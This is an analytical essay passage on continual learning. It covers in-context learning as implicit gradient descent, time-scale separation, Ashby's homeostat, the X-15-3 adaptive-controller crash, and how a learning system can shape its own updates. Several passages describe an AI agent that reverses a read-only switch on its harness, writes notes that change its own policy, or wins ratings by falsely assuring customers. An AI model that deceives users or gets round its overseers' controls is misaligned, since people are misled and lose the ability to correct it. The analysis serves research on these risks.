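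Abel and colleagues respond in two ways to the concern that their definition may be empty because anyone can reverse its result by editing a list. They conjecture that any definition of learning that involves settling down will need an arbitrary point of reference. They also argue that engineering narrows the choice. For someone building a neural network, the natural base set is every possible setting of its weights, the learning rule is gradient descent, and the available memory and computing power limit the network's size.

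The second reply is better, and Abel and colleagues' own experiment supports it. An agent moves through a grid that switches at random among 10 versions with different walls and rewards. The chance of a switch is 1 in 1,000 at each step, and the agent isn't told when one happens. The experiment compared Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 to Q-learning with a step size that shrank to zero. The learner with the constant step size earned more reward, averaged over 250 runs. Shrinking the step size to zero amounts to gradually switching the optimizer off, and the resulting loss of reward doesn't depend on which base set an analyst chooses.

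### Whether reading examples changes the weights

Language models seem to further support the sceptic's view. A help-desk model with frozen weights handles the next refund request differently after reading three solved cases. If reading those cases amounts to changing the weights, even a frozen model contains an optimizer, and the boundary falls somewhere inside a single pass through the network.

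von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave this idea a precise form. They simplified an attention layer by removing the softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions. They then showed how to set the layer's weights so that it reproduces one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem. Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with an answer yᵢ, and asks for the answer to a new input x_q. If gradient descent starts from a weight W of zero and takes one step of size η, its prediction is

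ŷ = (η / N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

Take two examples of the rule "double it", (1, 2) and (2, 4), with 3 as the new input and a step size of 0.3. Gradient descent first moves W from 0 to

0.15 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1.5

and then predicts 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which is part of the way to the right answer of 6. The attention layer never calculates W. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses those products to weight the answers:

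0.15 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 4.5

The arithmetic is the same, but the multiplications happen in a different order.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained layers of this kind on regression problems, the layers performed exactly as well as gradient descent, and their weights matched the construction. The researchers therefore called the trained models mesa-optimizers, but they expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Context Collapse* (2026) still lists gradient descent as one of several explanations. A rival explanation is that the model infers the task from the examples, much as a statistician would with Bayes' rule.

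Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the simplification. They consider a block of a Transformer, in which an attention layer feeds an MLP. Let A(x) be what attention passes on for the query x alone, A(C, x) what it passes on when the context C is also present, and W the first weights of the MLP. They look for a change to W that has the same effect as the context:

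(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

The smallest change that works is

ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

With single numbers in place of vectors, let W = 2, and suppose the context raises attention's output from 1 to 1.5. Then ΔW = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1 = 1. The updated weight without the context gives 3 × 1 = 3, and the original weight with the context gives 2 × 1.5 = 3, so everything later in the block is the same. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a 10-layer Transformer trained on linear regression, and the two calculations differed by about a millionth. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the text and to more realistic blocks. They too tested it on simple regression and left large models for later work.

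This identity alone is limited evidence of learning. Dherin and colleagues say that the weight change is "never performed on the hardware". The formula also holds for an untrained network with random weights, and for prompts that contain no task. They can write the series of changes, one for each token of context, as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way with a suitably chosen loss. Their regression experiments provide better evidence of learning, because the implicit changes reduced the error much as real fine-tuning did and pointed in similar directions.

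Each query also needs its own weight change. If the same context raises attention's output from 2 to 2.4 for another query, ΔW is 2 × 0.4 × 2 / 4 = 0.4, where before it was 1. So in general, no single set of new weights can replace the context exactly. By contrast, when the help desk's optimizer changes its logit, the new value applies to every later ticket. Dherin and colleagues can fit one compromise change to as many as 100 queries, and in a one-layer regression model that change also worked well on new queries.

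### Doubts about real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some setting of a Transformer's weights carries out gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that the weights of ordinary language models do so. They point out that most of the evidence concerns the first claim, because it comes from weights chosen by hand or from models trained directly on the kind of task used to test them. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, von Oswald's construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, but the real matrices are much less sparse.

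The order of the examples gives them another argument. Swapping the two examples in the regression problem above leaves the sum at 30 and the prediction at 4.5, but reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. Some versions of gradient descent process examples one at a time, so order affects them too, but Shen and colleagues found LLaMA-7B considerably more sensitive to order than those versions.

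Shen and colleagues also compared putting examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt with fine-tuning the model on them, using between one and eight examples from each of four text-classification datasets. Prompting usually gave better accuracy, and the two methods shifted the model's word probabilities in different ways. On a dataset of news topics, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%. They conclude that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and training is still an open hypothesis.

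Their tests used models that are now old and small, and they could not check every subset of weights where a hidden gradient step might occur. The results still count against the claim that ordinary language models run gradient descent as they read. They don't affect the identity that Dherin and colleagues derived, because it allows a different ΔW for every order of the examples. The sceptic can still use that identity, but only as another description of what a frozen model does.

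### Three ways to build the same learner

The descriptions of the lever machine agree about its behaviour but don't specify how it is built. Suppose an engineer builds three versions. The first stores the bit, and a separate circuit rewrites it after each pull. The second keeps a log of every payout and counts the failures before each choice. The third stores nothing. Its levers display the most recent pull and whether it paid, and a fixed table turns that display into the next choice. All three produce the six rounds shown earlier and will pull right in round 7.

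Then the engineer discovers that a faulty sensor caused the failure in round 2, and she deletes every record of the failure she can find. Another time, she leaves the records alone and blocks all writing inside the machine.

| Build | What it stores after round 6 | Round 7 after she deletes the false failure | What happens if she blocks writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | Right, since it has no record to delete | It pulls right from then on |
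| Log | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | Left, since it now counts two failures | It pulls right from then on |
| Display | Nothing | Right, since it reads only round 6 | Nothing, as it never writes |

She can see from the log which rounds led to the current choice, but the bit records only the result. ChatGPT users see the same difference when they delete a chat and the memory saved from it remains. In the display version, there is no internal update for her to stop, and if she covers the display, the machine can't choose.

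The sceptic may answer that an intervention replaces λ with another function, λ′. It does, but λ′ depends on the build, and λ contains no information about the build. She could also count the engineer's interventions as part of the history. The three machines then no longer share a function, and the boundary she called a choice of description shows up in their behaviour.

The difference can matter a good deal. Suppose the left lever pays 80% of the time and the right lever 40%. The working machine leaves the left lever after 20% of its pulls there and leaves the right lever after 60%. In the long run it makes

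0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

of its pulls on the left, and earns 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70 per pull. If the engineer freezes the stored bit on the left, the machine earns 0.80. If the two levers then swap their payout rates, the frozen machine drops to 0.40, while the working one soon returns to 0.70.

Bowling and Elelimy would judge the learner against what fixed policies would have earned in the situations it met. By that standard, the working machine falls short by 0.10 per pull for as long as the payouts stay the same, so a system that never stops learning can still do worse than one of its own snapshots.

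### What happens when the update rule is off

The blocked circuit suggests a test for real systems. An assessor starts with two copies of the same snapshot. She blocks the update rule in one copy, leaves everything else running, and gives both copies the same kind of work. If the blocked copy can still do its job and the two copies come to behave differently, the system has a separate optimizer that affects what it does. If blocking the rule breaks the system, the updating was part of how the policy works. If the copies never differ, the rule has no effect, and the assessor can treat the system as frozen.

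Composer passes. The blocked copy is the current checkpoint, which goes on writing code perfectly well without Cursor's training program. Both copies stay identical until the next release, about five hours later, and the differences can then build up with each round. (How slow updates have to be before an assessor can ignore them is a question about speed, which this test doesn't answer.)

ChatGPT's background memory process should also pass this test. If OpenAI stopped the process but kept using the stored profile, the assistant would still answer questions, but it would keep recommending restaurants in a city the user had left. The test requires a switch that stops the system from writing memories but still lets it read them, and a user's memory setting may stop both. Gemini's setting stops new memories without deleting old ones, so it comes close to the required switch if Gemini still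 reads the old ones.

For a coding agent such as Claude Code, the engineer can make the file of project notes read-only. The agent can still work from its existing notes, but it can't save a new warning for later. This counts as a pass, although she has blocked one of the policy's own actions rather than a training program. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use "harness" for everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tools and memory. They note that people can inspect and edit the harness from outside, and that the agent can edit it too. The read-only setting therefore works as a switch only if the agent lacks permission to reverse it.

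Chen and colleagues also point out that changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely, unlike revised answers or test-time weight updates. Blocking an update rule prevents further changes but does not undo earlier ones. For example, a coding agent with a misleading note in its file will keep following the note after the file becomes read-only.

In-context learning, the most widely used of the deployed cases, fails this test because it has no separate learning rule that an engineer could block. Deleting the solved refund cases removes the examples but not the model's ability to learn from them, and disabling attention would cripple the model. The engineer can't switch off the implicit weight change that Dherin and colleagues describe either, because the hardware never carries it out.

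Niu and colleagues distinguish methods that change a model's state during use from methods that only use more computation on a question, but say the boundary is "not strict". Some cases combine learning with extra computation. In test-time reinforcement learning, for example, the model can still take a vote among its own answers if an engineer switches off the update.

Among the research systems, TTT-Discover passes this test. Its developers ran a similar test when they gave a frozen model the same number of attempts. The model of Tandon and colleagues also passes, because it can still process the text in its attention window when the gradient steps are turned off, though it no longer stores earlier text in its weights.

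The result is less clear for network layers that take a small gradient step on every token in normal operation. If such a layer is the network's only way to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, blocking the step does as much damage as removing attention from an ordinary language model, and it makes little sense to call the step a separate optimizer. If the network also has attention layers, an engineer may be able to switch off the step with only a modest loss of performance.

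## How the speed of updating affects separate analysis

Blocking an update rule can show that a system has a separate optimizer, but not that an analyst can study the policy by itself, because the optimizer may change the policy during the task being studied. A programmer who works with Composer for an hour usually deals with a single checkpoint, whereas a model that trains on its own output gets new weights every thousand tokens or so. Between these cases, separability is a matter of degree and depends largely on the speed of updating. The policy is easiest to study separately under time-scale separation, in which the optimizer changes it so slowly that an analyst can treat it as fixed.

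### Ashby's two loops

W. Ross Ashby built his theory of learning on a difference in speed. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he tried to explain how a nervous system could be a machine and still learn behaviour that keeps an animal alive. In his account, the animal and its surroundings form a fast loop in which the animal's movement changes what it senses, and what it senses changes its next movement.

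A second loop depends on essential variables, such as body temperature, blood sugar and oxygen (Di Paolo, 2006, *A framework for adaptive behaviour*). While these stay within their limits, the loop does nothing. If one leaves its limits, the loop keeps changing the settings that control the animal's reactions until the variable returns. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes Ashby's later definition, in which this loop works intermittently and "at a much slower order of speed".

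Ashby called such a system ultrastable and compared it with an automatic pilot. When a plane rolls to the right, an ordinary autopilot moves the ailerons (hinged surfaces on the wings) to roll it back to the left. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the autopilot keeps making every roll worse. An ultrastable autopilot would also make the roll worse at first, but the roll would soon pass a limit. The autopilot's settings would then begin to change, and it would keep the first setting that levelled the plane.

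### Where control lies in the homeostat

Ashby completed a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in March 1948. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet. Each unit sent a current to the other three that moved their magnets, and the current grew as the sending unit's magnet swung further from the centre. The movement caused by a small push either died away or grew until the magnets reached the ends of their range, depending on the strength and direction of the connections.

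When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a stepping switch moved to its next position and gave the unit's connections new values, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each allowed 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. The switches stopped as soon as a combination brought the magnets back. In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the machine changed settings three times before it became stable again. In another he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of when he built the machine. The machine found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable when he removed the fibre.

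If someone nudges a magnet while the homeostat is stable, the existing connections bring it back and the switches play no part. The current settings, the homeostat's equivalent of a snapshot, are then in control. If someone reverses a connection, the current settings may make each swing larger, and then only the second loop can restore stability. The second loop's control is crude because it picks each new setting blindly and can only reject the bad ones.

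Di Paolo points out that an ultrastable system can be described either as one complex regulator that copes with both frequent small pushes and occasional changes of circumstances, or as a simple regulator that reorganises itself when circumstances change. He traces this ambiguity to the different time scales. The homeostat's connections are fixed parameters to someone who watches it for a few seconds, but variables to someone who watches it for an hour.

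The second loop also has to wait long enough to test whether a setting works. Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* reports that Ashby suggested checking the essential variables only about every three seconds. A magnet needs time to swing back, and a switch that moved a hundred times a second would discard good settings before they could take effect.

Battle used the same interval in a small wheeled robot that has to stay within range of a lamp. The robot changes its settings at random when the light becomes too dim, and Battle counts a setting as stable if it lasts a minute, or 20 trials. One successful setting drove the robot backwards around the lamp every 6.7 seconds. A single three-second trial covers less than half of that orbit, so it could not have shown that the robot would keep circling. Many other settings made the robot spin on the spot, which also kept the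 light level steady.

### When the slow process can be treated as fixed

Stochastic approximation, the mathematics of procedures that learn step by step from noisy measurements, gives a more exact version of Ashby's condition. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, considers two coupled procedures:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ [h(xₙ, yₙ) + noise]

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + bₙ [g(xₙ, yₙ) + noise]

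The functions h and g determine the direction of each change, and both depend on the current x and y. The step sizes a and b shrink over time, but b shrinks faster, so the ratio b/a approaches zero.

Under this condition, an analyst can study x as if y were constant, or "quasi-static" in Borkar's term. When studying y, she can assume that x has already settled where it would for the current y. *Multi Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (2021) compares this to a nested loop, in which the inner loop finishes before the outer one takes its next step. Here both processes run at the same time, but y's small step size has much the same effect. For a continual learner, x could be a conversation or a half-finished program, and y the policy's weights.

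Besides the condition on speed, the standard analysis requires that x have exactly one stable resting point for each fixed y, and that this point not jump when y changes slightly. Borkar also assumes that both procedures stay bounded, and notes that this usually needs a separate proof.

If the speeds are too close, x never catches up. Suppose x closes half of the gap between itself and y at each step, and y rises by 0.01 per step. The gap settles where each step's closing equals the rise:

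0.5 × gap = 0.01, so gap = 0.02

If y rises by 0.01 per step, an analyst who treats y as fixed expects x to reach it exactly and is wrong by 0.02. If y rises by 0.5 per step, the gap settles at 1, so the analyst's error is 50 times larger. The error grows in proportion to the speed of y, with no threshold between the two cases.

Borkar's paper is mainly about what happens when x doesn't have a single resting point. For example, a support conversation might become friendly or quarrelsome under the same weights, depending on how it starts. The customer's rating, and therefore the next update, would depend on which it became. The analyst could then work out a set of directions in which the weights might move, but she could not tell from the snapshot alone which one they would take.

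Engineers also often keep their step sizes constant, so the ratio between them never reaches zero. Madhusudanarao and Singh (2026), in *Stationary Bias and Extrapolation in Nonlinear Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, show that this generally leaves an average error that a longer run doesn't remove. Part of the error comes from curvature. Suppose good and bad weeks keep moving the help desk's logit between 1 and 3. The probability of a refund then alternates between about 0.73 and 0.95 and averages 0.84, but a snapshot frozen at the average logit of 2 would grant refunds with probability 0.88. The frozen analysis is therefore slightly wrong even though the logit isn't drifting in either direction.

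Madhusudanarao and Singh assume that the system's learning doesn't affect its inputs, which is unrealistic for a help desk whose generosity attracts more requests. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) lets the inputs depend on the slow variable and still proves that the fast process follows its moving target with high probability. So separate analysis can still work when a policy influences its own inputs, provided the weights change slowly enough and the other conditions hold.

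### Two stable snapshots that fail together

Frequent switching can do more than add a small error. Suppose the help desk has x open refund cases and y open complaints. Snapshot one closes every refund case but turns each complaint into two new refund cases. Snapshot two closes every complaint but turns each refund case into two new complaints:

Snapshot one: (x, y) → (2y, 0)

Snapshot two: (x, y) → (0, 2x)

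If the shop keeps snapshot one in place, a single complaint, (0, 1), becomes two refund cases, (2, 0), and the next step closes both. Snapshot two closes the complaint immediately. Whatever the backlog, either snapshot clears it within two steps. The result is very different if an optimizer alternates between them at every step:

| Step | Snapshot in use | Refund cases | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
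| Start | None yet | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | One | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | Two | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | One | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Two | 0 | 16 |

By step 20 the shop would have more than a million complaints. An assessor who tested each snapshot separately would find that it cleared every backlog and would have no warning of this growth, because only the combined system is unstable. Saying that the combined system controls the outcome is informative here, because neither snapshot would produce the growth by itself.

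Slower switching solves the problem if the shop keeps every snapshot for at least two steps, because the backlog then always clears before the next change. Irregular switching is harder to judge. Suppose the optimizer chooses a snapshot by tossing a fair coin at each step, and one of the two choices always empties the backlog while the other doubles it. After ten steps, the backlog is empty in 1,023 runs out of 1,024 on average and has reached 1,024 cases in the other. A tester could easily watch a few hundred runs and never see the backlog grow that large.

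The shop could also make the snapshots safe at any switching speed. If each converted case produced 0.9 new cases on average instead of two, alternating the snapshots from (0, 1) would give an expected backlog of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. The expected total backlog would not grow at any step under either snapshot. The original snapshots clear the backlog eventually but can double it first, and rapid switching repeats the doubling without reaching the step that clears it.

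### Adaptive controllers that drift

Engineers have used continual learners in machinery for decades under the name adaptive control. A fast loop steers an aircraft or runs a pump, while a slower one adjusts the controller's gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to an error. By the early 1980s, researchers had proved that several such designs would remain stable.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues then showed that these proofs depended on an accurate model of the machine. Real machines have fast vibrations and delays that the model leaves out. In their examples, a rapidly varying command or a small but persistent disturbance could push the gains up until these effects made the system unstable.

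A simple controller shows how the drift works. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose its gain rises each second by the square of the error it measures. If the machine settles down perfectly, the error disappears and the gain stops rising. But a slightly noisy sensor keeps the average squared error at 0.01, so the gain goes up by 0.01 every second. If it starts at 5 and the real machine can only tolerate a gain of 17, trouble begins after

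(17 − 5) / 0.01 = 1,200 seconds

or 20 minutes. If an engineer froze the controller at any earlier moment and tested it, she would correctly find it stable. The gain changes slowly throughout, but once it passes 17, oscillations can build up within seconds.

### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew at up to Mach 6.7. One of the aircraft, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which kept its gain as high as it could without setting off large oscillations. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* records tests up to 354,200 feet. During development, engineers had problems with structural resonance and with limits on how fast the actuators could move the control surfaces, effects that simple models often leave out.

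On November 15, 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying X-15-3 near the top of its climb. According to NASA's timeline, he reported at 10:33:39 that the controls seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later that he was in a spin. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* says he lost control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. The aircraft came out of the spin at 10:34:30, upside down and in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself. With the gain still high, the aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently as it fell into denser air, until it broke apart, killing Adams.

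The accident board attributed the crash to more than the controller. It concluded that Adams had lost control through a combination of distraction, misreading his instruments and possible vertigo. An electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and added to his workload, and the adaptive controller's oscillation then led to the break-up. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the disturbance to an experiment on board and treats it as the initiating event. To address the human causes, the board recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening of future pilots for sensitivity to vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

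Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash more narrowly to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", meaning one that was stable under the conditions its designers had assumed but could fail outside them. This explanation fits the final dive better than the whole accident. The aircraft was already far off course before the limit cycle began, and the MH-96 mattered most in the seconds when recovery might still have been possible.

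The dive also shows that slower updating isn't always safer. The aircraft was falling at about 160,000 feet a minute, so the density of the surrounding air roughly tripled every ten seconds. A gain that suits thin air can be far too high in dense air. The controller therefore had to adjust the gain quickly enough to keep up with the changing density, but slowly enough that its adjustments didn't interact with the aircraft's own pitching.

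*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes the same tension in learning systems. Some methods treat a changing environment as a series of fixed ones, which works if each differs only slightly from the last. If the environment changes faster, a self-driving car may crash before it has adapted. Tomashevskiy also stresses that a system has to respect its safety limits while it adapts, and that designers often don't know in advance what limits future conditions will require.

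The engineering record does not show that adaptation should always be avoided. NASA's *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident in which crew were lost on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA has since chosen an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket, and the design borrows ideas from the X-15.

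### From hours to tokens

To place a learning AI system on this scale, an assessor can count how many updates happen while the system carries out one task.

| System | Work between updates | Updates within one task |
|---|---|---|
| Composer | About five hours of use | Usually none in a one-hour task |
| Claude Code's project notes | One session, if the agent adds a note | None from the file, which it reads when the next session starts |
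| Learning help desk | One ticket | None within a reply |
| TTT-Discover | 512 attempts at the problem | 50 in a complete search |
| Test-time training on incoming text | About 1,000 tokens | Four or five in a 5,000-token report |
| Layers that take a gradient step on every token | One token | 5,000 in a 5,000-token report |

The number of updates during a task depends on what the assessor counts as a task. With an update every five hours, a one-hour job with Composer has about a one-in-five chance of overlapping a new release, while a ten-hour job would normally overlap two. If Cursor's agents start to work alone for longer, as the company expects, separate analysis will become less accurate even if the update interval stays the same.

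A very fast updater can be easier to analyse than one of moderate speed. If a layer changes at every token, an assessor studying a whole report can treat those changes as part of the policy's ordinary working memory, as she would with in-context learning. The rule for making the changes stays fixed. The hardest case is test-time training on incoming text, where the weights change too often within a single report to count as fixed, but too rarely for the changes to average out.

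### Nested learning

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google Research replace the division between policy and optimizer with a series of levels. They describe a model as a set of learning problems, each with its own stream of data, ordered by how often each updates its parameters. After release, an ordinary Transformer has only the two extremes of update frequency, because attention adds to its working record at every token and the MLP weights never change. The optimizer has levels too. Many optimizers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients, which Behrouz and colleagues treat as a small memory that learns from those gradients.

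The paper's model, Hope, fills in the middle of the range with a chain of MLP blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. In the paper's reported results, Hope did better than Transformers of similar size on language modelling and reasoning. These models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems, but the description of levels doesn't depend on how well Hope performs.

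When a model has several levels, whether one counts as policy or optimizer depends on which other part it is compared with. A block that updates every 256 tokens acts as an optimizer for the faster parts whose behaviour it shapes, but it is part of the policy for any slower process that adjusts it. Suppose a model has levels that update every 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens, and an assessor wants to analyse a 1,000-token answer. The fastest level changes 1,000 times and the next about 62 times, so she may be able to average over the changes in both. The slowest level usually doesn't change during the answer, and she can then treat it as fixed. But the level that updates every 256 tokens changes three or four times, so neither simplification works well and she has to follow each update.

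Ordering the levels by speed doesn't show that they can be analyzed separately. A level that updates every 16 tokens is slower than one that updates every 8, but the difference is too small to treat the slower one as fixed. Behrouz and colleagues also order the levels by how often they change, without accounting for how far they move each time.

### Slow changes that add up

The slow process in a two-time-scale analysis can still move far over time. Madhusudanarao and Singh measure speed by the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one. If that ratio is 0.001, the slow variable needs about 1,000 units of fast time to move substantially. An analysis that treats the slow variable as fixed is reliable for a few dozen units, but after several thousand the variable may be far from its starting value.

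Suppose the help desk's logit starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 a day. The probability of granting a late refund rises by at most a quarter of a percentage point a day, so a daily comparison would hardly detect the change. After a year the logit is 3.65 and the probability has risen from 0.5 to about 0.97. A snapshot taken in January is therefore a good guide to the system's behavior the next day but almost no help in predicting its behavior in December.

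Repeated fine-tuning can damage a language model's safety training, and this damage also builds up over several stages. Hou and colleagues therefore conclude that researchers need to measure forgetting over the whole sequence of stages instead of within a single one.

Fast updates don't necessarily add up to more change, because the model that trains on incoming text resets with each document, while Composer builds on its earlier updates. An assessor needs to know how long the changes last as well as how often they happen. The model that resets is harder to assess on a single document, while Composer is harder to assess when forecasting next year's behaviour.

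### One update can be enough

A low update rate doesn't guarantee small changes. The homeostat could stay at one setting for hours and then replace its connections with random ones in a single step.

The help desk's formula allows equally sudden changes. Suppose a clerk mistypes a reward of 1 as 100 after the agent grants a late refund at p = 0.5. With the usual step size, the logit changes by

0.5 × 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 25

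and p becomes so close to 1 that the agent would refuse only about one late refund in 70 billion. Later ratings can't undo the mistake, because each step is proportional to 1 − p. A penalty of −1 for the next refund would lower the logit by less than a hundred-billionth. The update rule could then run after every ticket for years without correcting the policy, and an assessor who measured only the recent rate of change would find a system that looked frozen.

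Large steps are also common in text memories, where the system can replace a whole instruction in one write. If the help desk's agent adds "approve every late refund" to its notes, the next customer may face a very different refund policy, even if the notes had not changed for a year.

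## When a system influences its own updates

The agent may itself have written the new note that changes the help desk's refund policy. The optimizer influences the policy in both frozen systems and continual learners, but only in a continual learner does the released policy also influence the optimizer. The policy may therefore have some control over what it becomes.

However, a person or system can affect the weights without controlling them. The clerk who mistyped a reward of 1 as 100 changed the agent more than any customer did, but he wasn't trying to make it behave in any particular way.

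### From policy back to optimizer

A system most often influences its own updates through the data it generates. The help desk's update rule can use only the reply the agent gave, so the agent's habits determine which replies customers rate. Suppose the agent grants a late refund request with 99% probability and otherwise explains the rules, even though explaining them would earn more reward. The chance that it handles 100 late requests without once explaining the rules is over a third (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In that case, if refunds earn any positive reward, each of the 100 updates makes a refund slightly more likely.

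*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports this effect in language models that had to decide whether to switch to another action after a failure. Reinforcement learning usually moved the models towards the best policy, so they switched more where switching helped and less where it didn't. But when switching was rare in the text the models had first learned from, reinforcement learning did not discover it and made it even rarer.

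The policy also affects the requests it receives. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites evidence that chatbot users experiment at first and later settle into what works, and that their early conversations shape these habits. If a help desk handles someone's first few questions badly, that person may never ask it harder ones.

Some systems write the material they learn from. The test-time training model of Tandon and colleagues takes gradient steps on its own output, and a coding agent can add notes to a file that its next session will read. The agent also decides when to learn, because it chooses whether to save a note. The single-logit help desk doesn't control when it learns, because its rule runs after every ticket.

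A policy can affect the reward as well. A support agent could earn a thumbs-up by solving a customer's problem, or by falsely assuring him that the money is on its way. Composer's broken tool calls affected the reward differently, by keeping likely failures out of the calculation.

### Influence, reward and aim

A system's influence on its own updates comes in three grades. In the lowest, its behaviour affects the updates, but that effect doesn't explain the behaviour. For example, an agent that gives generous refunds attracts more refund requests, which change its weights, but it would be just as generous if the refunds attracted nobody. In the second grade, the influence is rewarded, meaning that its effect on later data or updates raises the system's score and the optimizer strengthens the behaviour for that reason. In the highest, the system aims at the influence, which requires the policy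 to represent the effect and act to bring it about.

A system's influence can raise its score without the optimizer responding to that influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this distinction. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

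If generosity brings the help desk more customers who always rate a refund highly, there is an incentive to attract them. The single-logit update rule hides this incentive because it does not account for a reply's effect on later tickets. A rule that credited replies for later ratings could reveal the incentive, even though the ratings would be the same.

A system can pursue an incentive without intending to. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent that doesn't believe it can influence something therefore doesn't intend to influence it, even if it does. The single-logit agent has no model of its customers, so it cannot intend to attract them, whichever update rule it uses.

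*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) also separates incentives from intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a looser definition of intent, which requires only that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition depends more on the observer's judgment, and people may disagree about where planning starts.

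An experiment can separate the two lower grades. If changing the agent's replies changes its later weights, the agent has causal influence over its updates. The experimenter can then break the link between that influence and the score, for example by sending the agent the same mix of tickets regardless of its behaviour. If training no longer strengthens the behaviour, the influence was rewarded. Finding an aim is harder because it requires evidence about what the policy represents internally.

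### Learners that exploited changes in their own data

Krueger and colleagues coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender meant to predict clicks can improve by making better predictions, or by changing its audience until clicks are easier to predict. Such a shift isn't always harmful. An effective collision warning changes its own data because drivers who heed it have fewer crashes.

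They built two small tests in which the intended solution ignores the shift. In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best immediate guess for each. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Say both numbers have a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives an expected squared error of

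1 + 1 = 2

per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for one of them every time gives, from the second round on,

(1 + 0.25) + 0 = 1.25

The bad guess increases the error in this round but reduces it by at least as much in the next. Ordinary gradient descent does not account for this later reduction, because each step reduces only the current error and so pulls the guess back towards zero.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

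| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The agent learned by Williams's rule and counted only the current reward, so it should have defected. Cooperation counts as failure because it shows that the agent responded to an effect it was supposed to ignore.

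The basic learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner still optimized only for the present, and the performance measure was the same, but large populations with short intervals between replacements often failed both tests.

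The outer loop seems to have exploited the shift in two ways. One was to evaluate learners over longer periods than their own update rule did. To check this, the team replaced the original outer loop with one that applied Williams's rule to the total reward for an interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

The other way depends on a correlation between past and present moves. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats itself mostly earns −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so its reward estimates for the two moves can end up close together. For this reason, Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. The team had to arrange the starting conditions to get this result, and without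 that setup the agent always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. Context swapping cut failures to near the basic learners' level in both tests, although groups of 10 learners with replacement after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

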